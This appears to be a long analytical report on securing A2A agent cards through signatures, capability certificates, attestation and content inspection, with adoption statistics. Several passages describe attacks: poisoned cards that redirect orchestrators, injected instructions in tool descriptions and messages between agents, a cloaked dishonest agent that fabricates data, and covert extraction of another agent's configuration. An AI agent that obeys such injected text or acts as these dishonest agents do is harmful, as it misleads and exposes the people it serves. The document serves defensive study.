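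A capability certificate could expose the lie if it listed no tool for looking up bridge heights, but someone would have to compare that list with the card. Once a reviewer has read the source code, attestation can support a claim about what the program does, such as that it doesn't store addresses, but it can't show that the bridge data are accurate.

Of the measures in the table, only content inspection has any effect on manipulative text. The orchestrator's model reads the description before it contacts the planner, so the text may do harm before attestation begins.

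There is little evidence on how often poisoned cards succeed. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, *Agent card poisoning*, a 2026 conference paper by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar, showed that manipulated cards can redirect orchestrators to an attacker's address. It also evaluated ways to detect such cards in a controlled testbed. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give no success rates and don't mention whether the defences included signatures.

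The closest broad measurement comes from *MCPTox* (2025), which reports that poisoned MCP tool descriptions succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across the models and settings tested. Existing benchmarks place attack text in a tool's output. The same text mostly failed when it was placed in a tool's description, where it is less prominent in the model's context, so success rates from ordinary prompt-injection tests probably don't carry over to agent cards.

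### Changes behind an unchanged card

If Northway's planner gains a payment tool, the certificate check stops it only when the parcel company receives a truthful list of the planner's current tools. Attestation can supply that list when the measured program compiles it. But the hardware cannot determine whether a payment tool is acceptable without an approved list for comparison. Zhou makes the same point about TEEs, noting that an attested agent can still acquire tools without permission. The two measures therefore work much better together in this case.

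A swapped model is harder to detect with a certificate. In one of Zhou's live tests, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system detected the mismatch. This check works if the parcel company's software can see which model the agent calls. If the software has to ask Northway, Northway can give the approved name even when the agent uses a different model.

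Attestation prevents a model swap when the measurement covers the model file. When the planner calls a closed model on another company's machines, an auditor has to replay past requests instead, which detects the swap only after the planner has used the substituted model.

The last case is an agent that misbehaves even though its card contains nothing false. Li and colleagues tested something close to this with their capability-cloaking attack, which put one dishonest agent with a harmless-looking card in an otherwise honest system. The system never detected the attack, and its scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

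The dishonest agent had instructions to invent all its data, inflate every number by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and add a banner stating that everything was fabricated. The 100% success rate is therefore better evidence that the sample software lacked any relevant check than that such agents are hard to detect.

Li and colleagues recommend a version of A2A that cryptographically binds an agent's identity and capabilities and makes them attestable. But a certificate based on a tool list would probably have failed to detect this agent. Its instructions forbade it to use tools, so it didn't need to add any, and its list could have matched an approved one. Attestation could have detected the agent if the measurement had included its instructions.

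A dishonest agent can also do harm through conversation alone. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that demonstrated the unauthorised share purchase, built another demonstration in which the remote agent stole information. According to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, the agent gradually extracted the other agent's tool configurations and chat history by asking a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions. A certificate wouldn't stop either attack, because it limits only the dishonest agent's own tools, and in both cases the victim's agent did the damage by answering questions or buying shares. Content inspection doesn't help either, because it examines the card, not the conversation.

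*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for instructions injected through messages between agents. Attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but did more damage, because one compromised agent could bring down the whole system. The attacker in that study controlled some of the text an agent processed, not the agent itself. A dishonest agent writes its own messages, so its attacks may well succeed more often.

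### Zhou's twelve attacks

Zhou makes the broadest claim for combining measures, listing twelve attacks and arguing that a system needs to meet three requirements to deal with them all:

- **Capability integrity:** a certificate ties the agent to its model and tools.
- **Behavioural verifiability:** someone can check, by attestation, replay or mathematical proof, that the declared model produced the output.
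- **Interaction auditability:** every exchange leaves a record that nobody can secretly alter. Zhou uses a ledger in which both agents sign each entry, and each entry contains hashes of the input, the output and the previous entry.

The outcomes in the table come from Zhou's evaluation.

| Attack | Requirement that answers it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains a tool without approval | Capability integrity | Prevented |
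| Someone swaps the model | Behavioural verifiability | Detected |
| Someone changes a tool's code but not its name | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| Agent grants a sub-agent more access than it has | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| Attacker fabricates a certificate chain | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| Agents delegate more deeply than allowed | Capability integrity | Prevented |
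| Agents pool their credentials | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| Someone alters the log after an incident | Interaction auditability | Detected |
| Agents dispute who caused an error | Behavioural verifiability and interaction auditability | Resolved |
| Poisoned text enters through a tool's output | Interaction auditability | Traced |
| Injected instructions persist through several stages | Interaction auditability | Traced |
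| Agent's output carries a phishing link or leaks data | Behavioural verifiability | Detected |

With all three requirements in place, every attack has a defence. Six attacks have no defence without capability integrity, three without behavioural verifiability, and four without interaction auditability.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhou chose both the attacks and the requirements. Every attack on the list has a matching requirement, so a system that meets all three necessarily has no gaps. Only two of the route planner's ten cases, the added tool and the swapped model, have a direct counterpart on the list. The list omits lookalike publishers, replayed cards and manipulative descriptions. Zhou also assumes that attackers can't compromise organisations, which excludes a dishonest Northway, and leaves the content of data flows to other defences.

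An attack also doesn't count as undefended if someone can trace it afterwards. Zhou's system prevents only six of the twelve. In the two traced attacks, the agent reads the poisoned text and acts on it. An auditor later asks the parties for the original messages, checks them against the hashes in the ledger, and finds where the poisoned text entered. This can establish who was responsible, but by then the customers' addresses may have leaked. The auditor also finds the phishing link only by replaying the request afterwards.

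Zhou's system prevents none of these last three attacks. They may be the most realistic on the list because they come from recorded tests of an NVIDIA research assistant, in which all 2,596 security attacks succeeded without guardrails.

Zhou tested the other nine attacks with automated unit tests. These show that the code rejects a prepared example of each attack, but they don't show whether it would withstand a determined attacker. A live system of five agents then detected all seven attacks it faced, none of which involved prompt injection. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

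For comparison, Zhou ran the same attacks against OAuth, a standard for granting access, and OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does. Neither detected any of the attacks, but they weren't designed to compare an agent's tools with a certificate.

Zhou's table of requirements lists the dispute over blame as needing both behavioural verifiability and interaction auditability, but a later table lists it as resolved without behavioural verifiability. The paper also assigns the two injection attacks to interaction auditability in one place and to behavioural verifiability in another.

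### Different questions and real conflicts

The views differ partly because they address different attacks. Li and colleagues treat the security of multi-agent systems as primarily a matter of what the protocol enforces, and want cards that clients can verify. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues focus on how the card's text affects a model. An inspector who reads ten nearly identical cards often can't tell which is the original. Checking signatures can help with that, but it doesn't reveal whether the original contains hidden instructions. A company that mainly fears outsiders tampering with honest publishers' cards should start with signatures, whereas one that lets its orchestrator delegate work to agents from unknown publishers needs inspection at least as much.

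A2A lets Northway keep its tools, memory and model private, and a publisher signature doesn't change that. But capability certificates and attestation work only if Northway reveals some of its workings to the customer or a third party. Selective disclosure reduces how much Northway must reveal, but doesn't let it keep everything private.

The views also conflict over who may approve a change. With publisher signing, Northway can issue a new card as soon as it adds its toll-payment tool, and customers who trust its key will accept the card automatically. An independent certifier can hold up deliveries until it has approved the tool. Northway may see this as an outsider's veto over its own product, while the parcel company may want a certificate for exactly this reason. A contract that lists which changes need approval would reduce disputes, but someone still has to decide whether adding a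 payment tool should be one of them.

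## What deployment costs and how far it has got

Northway and the parcel company might exchange emails for a week before they agree on whether a toll-payment tool needs approval. Once they agree, Zhou's software can check the resulting certificate in about 97 microseconds. The other cryptographic measures also take very little computing time, but the procedures around them need staff, deadlines and someone on call in case a signing key is stolen.

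### Computing time

| Operation | Time | Repetitions in a minute, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's basic certificate check | 97 microseconds | about 620,000 |
| Cartograph signing one tool description | under 2.3 milliseconds (22 in under 50) | more than 26,000 |
| Zhou's privacy-preserving check | 13.8 milliseconds | about 4,300 |
| SECCARD's fastest judge reading a card | 1.1 seconds | about 55 |
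| SECCARD's slowest judge reading a card | 16.9 seconds | 3 or 4 |

These figures come from separate projects, so only their rough sizes are comparable. Zhou's privacy-preserving check is about 140 times as slow as the basic one, but few people would notice it next to a language model that takes seconds to answer. Zhou reports an overhead below 0.02% in pipelines of 5 to 20 agents, though that percentage depends heavily on how slow the models are. In a step that takes two seconds, the basic check adds about 0.005% and the privacy-preserving one about 0.7%.

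The 97-microsecond check can't include asking a distant server whether the certificate has been revoked, because light in an optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres in that time. A verifier therefore needs a recent revocation list on its own machine. Otherwise it has to wait for a network reply, which often takes tens of milliseconds, hundreds of times as long as the check.

Content inspection is slow enough for the dispatcher to notice. If a registry search returns ten unfamiliar route planners, a judge that reads their cards one at a time needs between 11 seconds and nearly three minutes. Running ten judges at once shortens the wait but costs the same, though if the parcel company stores the verdicts, it pays to inspect each card only once. BAID's proofs are harder to fit into a working system because they take 15 seconds or more for each turn of a conversation.

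### Approvals, keys and caches

Suppose the parcel company runs 40 agents of its own, each with ten tools and weekly updates. Zhou estimates 520 certificate operations per agent per year, which comes to 20,800 for the company. A computer could check all the certificates in about two seconds total. If a person spent five minutes on each approval, the work would take 1,733 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Automatic renewal for routine releases would remove most of that work.

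Signatures involve less paperwork, but Northway has to decide who and what may use its signing key. A release script that signs any card it receives is convenient, but anyone who takes over the script can sign cards too. Having a second employee confirm every card is safer but delays urgent fixes. A reasonable compromise might be letting the script re-sign a card when only its version number has changed, and asking for confirmation when an address, login rule or any text has changed.

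A new version of the protocol also means new signatures. Version 1.0 changed several card fields, so a publisher with a signed 0.3 card had to rewrite it and sign it again, and might have to keep serving the old card to customers who hadn't upgraded.

Most of the work in a routine key change is getting customers to install the new key. If 300 companies keep Northway's public key in their own stores and 95% of them install the new key within a month, 15 still depend on the old one. Northway can keep signing with both keys, or drop the old key and let those 15 companies' orders fail.

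Theft is more urgent. For customers who download Northway's key set, the period in which a thief can use the key is at most:

```text
exposure = time until Northway notices
         + time to replace the key set
         + longest time a customer keeps a saved copy
```

If Northway notices after three days, needs two hours to replace the key, and lets customers save the key set for 24 hours, the total is 98 hours. Cutting the saved copy's lifetime to one hour reduces the total to 75 hours and raises downloads from 300 a day to 7,200, which an ordinary web server can easily handle. But any server outage longer than an hour would then stop every customer whose software requires a current key set.

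Most of the 98 hours pass before anyone notices. Northway could have its key management service record every signature, and compare that record each day with its list of releases. This would probably help more than a shorter cache lifetime. Customers who keep the key in their own stores have to delete it themselves, so Northway has to reach someone at each of those companies, possibly outside working hours.

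With certificates, an operator also has to choose what happens when the revocation service doesn't respond, a case that Zhou's yes-or-no revocation check leaves out. Treating no response as a revocation means that an outage stops deliveries, but treating it as approval lets an attacker who can block the connection keep using a stolen certificate.

Short-lived certificates avoid much of this problem. A certificate stolen at a random moment has on average half its life left, which is six months for a yearly certificate and 12 hours for a daily one. With daily certificates, the parcel company's 40 agents would need 14,600 a year, so software would have to issue them. If the issuer went down for more than a day, every agent would be left without a valid certificate.

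Cleaning up after an incident requires records that were already being kept when it happened, so the orchestrator should save the card's hash and the key's name with every task it sends. Without these records, the parcel company may learn that a false card was in circulation, but not which customers' addresses went to the attacker.

### One company, a consortium and the open web

The cost of deployment depends mainly on how many organisations have to cooperate. The table compares the parcel company's 40 internal agents, a delivery consortium of 30 members, and the open web, where an orchestrator uses agents it has had no previous contact with.

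| Setting and measure | Parties | Keys | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One company:** signatures | A platform team and the teams that run agents | One signing key pair, and its successor during a change | Sign at each release, distribute one public key, refuse unsigned cards |
| Certificates | The same, and whoever approves tools | A root key, an issuing key, a key pair per agent | Approve new tools, reissue after changes, maintain a revocation list |
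| Attestation | The same, and the chip maker | The hardware's keys, a session key pair per agent | Record the expected measurement of each release, update the list of accepted chips |
| **Consortium:** signatures | 30 members and a keeper of the member list | At least 30 signing key pairs | Check new members, announce key changes, maintain emergency contacts |
| Certificates | The same, a certifier, and someone to hear appeals | A shared root, issuing keys, a key pair per agent | Agree on permissions, set deadlines for approval and revocation |
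| Attestation | Members, chip makers and an independent verifier | Hardware keys, the verifier's key, session keys | Publish measurements, agree on who reviews the source code |
| **Open web:** signatures | Any publisher, any client, registries and domain registrars | At least one key pair per publisher, with no complete list | Link each key to an organisation, decide what to do with unknown and unsigned cards |
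| Certificates | The same, competing certifiers and log operators | Several roots, issuing keys, log keys | Choose certifiers, watch the logs, check revocation |
| Attestation | The same, chip makers, build services and reviewers | Hardware keys, build-service keys, session keys | Trace an unfamiliar program to its source code and find a trustworthy review |

#### One company

A single company can adopt signatures most easily because it controls both the publishers and the clients. It can put one public key into every client's configuration and reject unsigned cards from a date it chooses.

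Production teams may have more pressing problems. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), by Rachel Neriya Schifter, describes Buzz, an assistant built by the cloud data company Eon. About twenty of Buzz's specialist agents run inside one service, and Eon used A2A to reach specialists outside it, including agents its customers might build.

The biggest gap for Eon was that A2A had no adequate way to send the evidence behind an answer. If Buzz reports that 41,203 tasks succeeded last week, a colleague needs to be able to see where that number came from. Eon wrote an extension to send this evidence. A2A also had no dedicated field for the identity of the person asking, so Eon put the user's name in the conversation identifier, which works because Eon runs both ends. A signature on the agent card would have solved neither problem, since both concern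 what the agents exchange after one has chosen the other.

To add an outside agent, a customer's administrator pastes in a web address and login details, and the whole process can take minutes. Buzz downloads the agent's card, builds a tool description from the skills listed there, and can send the next question to the agent. The agent's own description therefore influences which questions it receives. Eon checks every address to prevent anyone from tricking its servers into contacting internal machines. It also has a switch that stops Buzz from choosing an agent unless a user asks for it by name. Eon was still on version 0.3 in August 2026, so it would have to upgrade to use the signing procedure in version 1.0.

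#### A consortium

A shared root reduces the consortium's 870 pairwise introductions to 60 steps, but the members have to agree on who holds the root, who pays for it, and who is liable if it certifies an impostor.

A consortium can make signatures compulsory only when its slowest member is ready. The official JavaScript software for version 1.0 came four months after the specification. Ghumare advises developers to plan for such gaps, because the project maintains six language kits and does not release them together. To require signed 1.0 cards in April, a consortium with JavaScript users would have needed those members to use unfinished software or write the checks themselves.

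Attestation also requires ongoing work. If each member runs one attested agent and updates it weekly, the consortium has to collect 1,560 expected measurements a year, and any measurement that arrives late stops an honest agent from working. The members would probably want to reserve attestation for jobs that involve customers' addresses or payments.

#### The open web

An open-web orchestrator has no shared contract to rely on, so it has to decide for itself how much to trust an unsigned card. It could start by recording failed checks without acting on them, to learn how many suppliers a strict rule would exclude. It could then require signatures only for sensitive jobs. For instance, the parcel company might ask an unknown agent for publicly available bridge heights, but send customers' addresses only to agents whose keys it has linked to real companies. The bridge heights could still be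 wrong, so a van driver might want a second source to confirm them.

Attestation is practical here only for a few agents, mainly open-source ones with build records that strangers can check.

### How many agents publish a card

Counts of public cards range from 65 to more than 900, partly because the people counting changed what they looked at. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a search of the hosts in APIs.io, a catalogue of web services that other programs can use. In July 2026 the catalogue contained 22,341 unique host names, of which 20,185 answered. Sixty-five providers served a card.

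Lane reports the 65 cards as 0.29% of reachable hosts, but that percentage is based on all 22,341 hosts. Among the hosts that answered, the share is 0.32%. Neither figure is a share of organisations, because one company can have separate hosts for its website, documentation and developer portal. Fifteen of the 65 cards were still at the address used before version 0.3, where a current client wouldn't look.

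Lane found that only ten cards passed every structural check. *The A2A Standard* (2026), an AI-generated report from API Evangelist based on Lane's search, says that only those ten were readable by a client that follows the specification. Later counts from APIs.io look very different. One is in *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), and the largest is in an undated copy of the catalogue's live page, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*.

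| Count | Providers with a card | Conformant | Near-conformant | Failed a hard check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 65 | 10 (15%) | 14 | 41 |
| 16 September 2026 | 226 | 160 (71%) | 10 | 56 |
| Undated live page | 421 | 258 (61%) | 39, by subtraction | 124 |

In *SAP Published An A2A Agent. Here Is How Oracle And Salesforce Compare*, Lane (2026) referred in November to an overview of 934 conformant cards. That figure is a number of cards, so it may not be comparable with the counts of providers.

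#### A mistaken standard for version 1.0

Some of the cards that failed in July were probably valid. Lane faulted publishers for using `supportedInterfaces` instead of `additionalInterfaces` and for leaving out a top-level `url`. But version 1.0 requires `supportedInterfaces` and has dropped the top-level `url`, so Lane was partly checking against version 0.3. Northway's card, which follows version 1.0, would have failed those checks.

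API Evangelist reports that the ten companies with correct cards scored lower on the general quality of their web services than the 41 with incorrect ones. It attributes this to the better companies having adopted cards early and not being told when the format changed. Another possible explanation is that the faulty checks would have marked down careful companies that had already upgraded to version 1.0.

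By September, APIs.io had stopped treating `supportedInterfaces` as a hard failure and had found mistakes in 52 of its 226 grades, 46 of which had been too harsh. Better grading can't explain the whole increase in conformant cards since July, when there were ten. Even if all 46 corrections turned a failing card into a conformant one, at least 114 cards would have been conformant under the old grades.

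Of the 56 cards that still failed in September, 53 lacked `protocolVersion`. In version 1.0 this field belongs inside each entry of `supportedInterfaces`, not at the top of the card. If APIs.io checks only the top level, some of those 53 cards are probably correct. A publisher who adds the field at the top level to satisfy APIs.io could have problems with strict 1.0 software, particularly if the card is signed.

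A card can be graded conformant without using version 1.0. The live page lists cards with the most skills first, and ten of its first 14 conformant cards declare some form of version 0.3. Their publishers would have to upgrade before following the procedure for signing a 1.0 card.

#### New cards without new agents

In September the catalogue also opened a registry where agents can enroll themselves. *The Toronto Room Did Not Argue With the Score* (Lane, 2026) mentions 26,755 scored providers. The 226 cards are about 0.8% of that total, but the July search counted hosts, so the two percentages can't show a rate of growth.

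Some companies have a card because their documentation service supplies one. Lane (2026) says in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* that most companies in a series of comparisons had this kind of card, with a single generic skill. Even in July, at least two of the ten conformant cards led to MCP servers, and three more described MCP servers behind their addresses. Lane suggests that companies wanted a standard file for describing their services to agents and had little interest in A2A itself. The number of cards could therefore rise much more than the number of agents that accept delegated work.

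A search of public addresses misses agents that companies use internally or share only with customers. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026, but an organisation can support a standard without publishing an agent. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) counts five users among 22 AI firms. Together with the 310 cards in the SECCARD survey, these counts suggest that public agent cards are still rare, but they are weak evidence about private use.

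### How many cards are signed

The only available count of signatures uses a small sample and comes from someone with a commercial interest. In *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, Pico examined 17 public cards on 9 May 2026, along with the card of AgentLair, the trust service behind the audit. AgentLair's card ranked first, and none of the other 17 had a signature or published a key set.

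Even if the 17 had been a random sample, finding no signatures would leave room for a true rate of up to about 16%:

```text
1 − 0.05^(1/17) = 0.16
```

The audited cards came from one registry and a web search, so they weren't a random sample, and the audit left out several that crashed its software. Pico advises publishers to put the signature in `card_signature`, while A2A calls the field `signatures`. If the audit looked only for `card_signature`, it would have missed any card signed correctly under A2A. There probably weren't many such cards, because the audit found no key sets, though A2A lets publishers distribute their keys in other ways.

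Pico, in *Every A2A agent card now has a free trust report page*, extends the claim to a registry of 50 cards, but less precisely. Pico describes signed capabilities as almost absent in one passage and says in another that nobody in the registry had signatures. Both accounts date from about two months after version 1.0, so the share of signed cards may have risen since. APIs.io downloads its registered cards every night and could probably count the signatures with little extra work.

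Nobody appears to have published a count of clients that verify signatures. Verification is much harder to measure than signing, because anyone can download a card to see whether it is signed, but the signature check happens inside the client's software. A publisher could count requests for its key set, since a client has little other reason to fetch one. That count would miss clients with their own trust stores and include curious visitors. A request also doesn't prove that the client would have rejected a bad signature.

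Publishers have little reason to sign their cards if customers don't check the signatures. Signing gives Northway another key to protect and another cause of failed orders, and the benefit depends on whether the parcel company's software checks the signature. The parcel company, in turn, can't easily require signatures until publishers sign. If it had required them in May, it couldn't have used any of the 17 agents in Pico's sample, at least as Pico graded them.

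### What moved adoption in earlier schemes

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the domain name system, is a discouraging precedent. The domain name system turns names such as northway.example into network addresses, and its central servers have used DNSSEC since July 2010. Fifteen years later, only a few per cent of .com domains had signatures, and roughly a third of internet users relied on servers that checked them. A domain's owner often has to coordinate keys between two companies and sees no obvious improvement afterwards, but mistakes are very visible. When the messaging company Slack tried to introduce DNSSEC in September 2021, it cut off a small share of its users for about a day.

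Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, spread much further. Zhou takes it as a model for agent certificates because it combined familiar components into something new. It succeeded partly because of its design and partly because browsers required it. Google's Chrome browser began requiring evidence of logging for certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule later that year. A certificate without that evidence became almost useless for a public website. Certificate authorities generally handled the logging, so most website owners didn't have to do anything. Today nearly every new certificate that those browsers accept is in a public log.

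Signatures are optional for agent cards, as they are in DNSSEC, but a few companies could apply the kind of pressure that browsers did. The Linux Foundation says that A2A works across the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If one of them rejected unsigned cards by default, publishers would have a reason to sign. A registry could do the same on a smaller scale. APIs.io already refuses to register an agent whose card fails any of three checks, and tells the publisher which one to fix. None of these checks involves a signature, but APIs.io could add one that does. The A2A project also has a validation tool, the A2A Inspector, but publishers have to know about it and choose to run it.

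Documentation services could take over the work that certificate authorities did for website owners. A service that already generates cards for its customers could sign them all after one software change. But if it used a single key, the signature would show only that the service had produced the card. The service would need a separate key for each customer and a way for customers to take their keys elsewhere.

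Government rules provide less direct pressure. Zhou cites the European Union's AI Act, which has provisions on traceability and conformity assessment. A company could probably satisfy those by keeping records of what its systems do, without signing any agent cards. The parcel company's purchasing department may have more influence, because it can make signed cards a condition in all forty supplier contracts.

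A2A also lacks a list of trusted certificate authorities, which browsers already had when they began to require logging. A cloud platform that demanded only a valid signature would still admit the lookalike northway-maps.example. APIs.io has a similar weakness. It says that serving a conformant card from one's own host is a bar "no spammer clears for free", but a lookalike domain costs only a few dollars a year. To stop the lookalike, a platform would have to decide which issuers may vouch for a company's identity and deal with complaints from the companies those issuers turn away.
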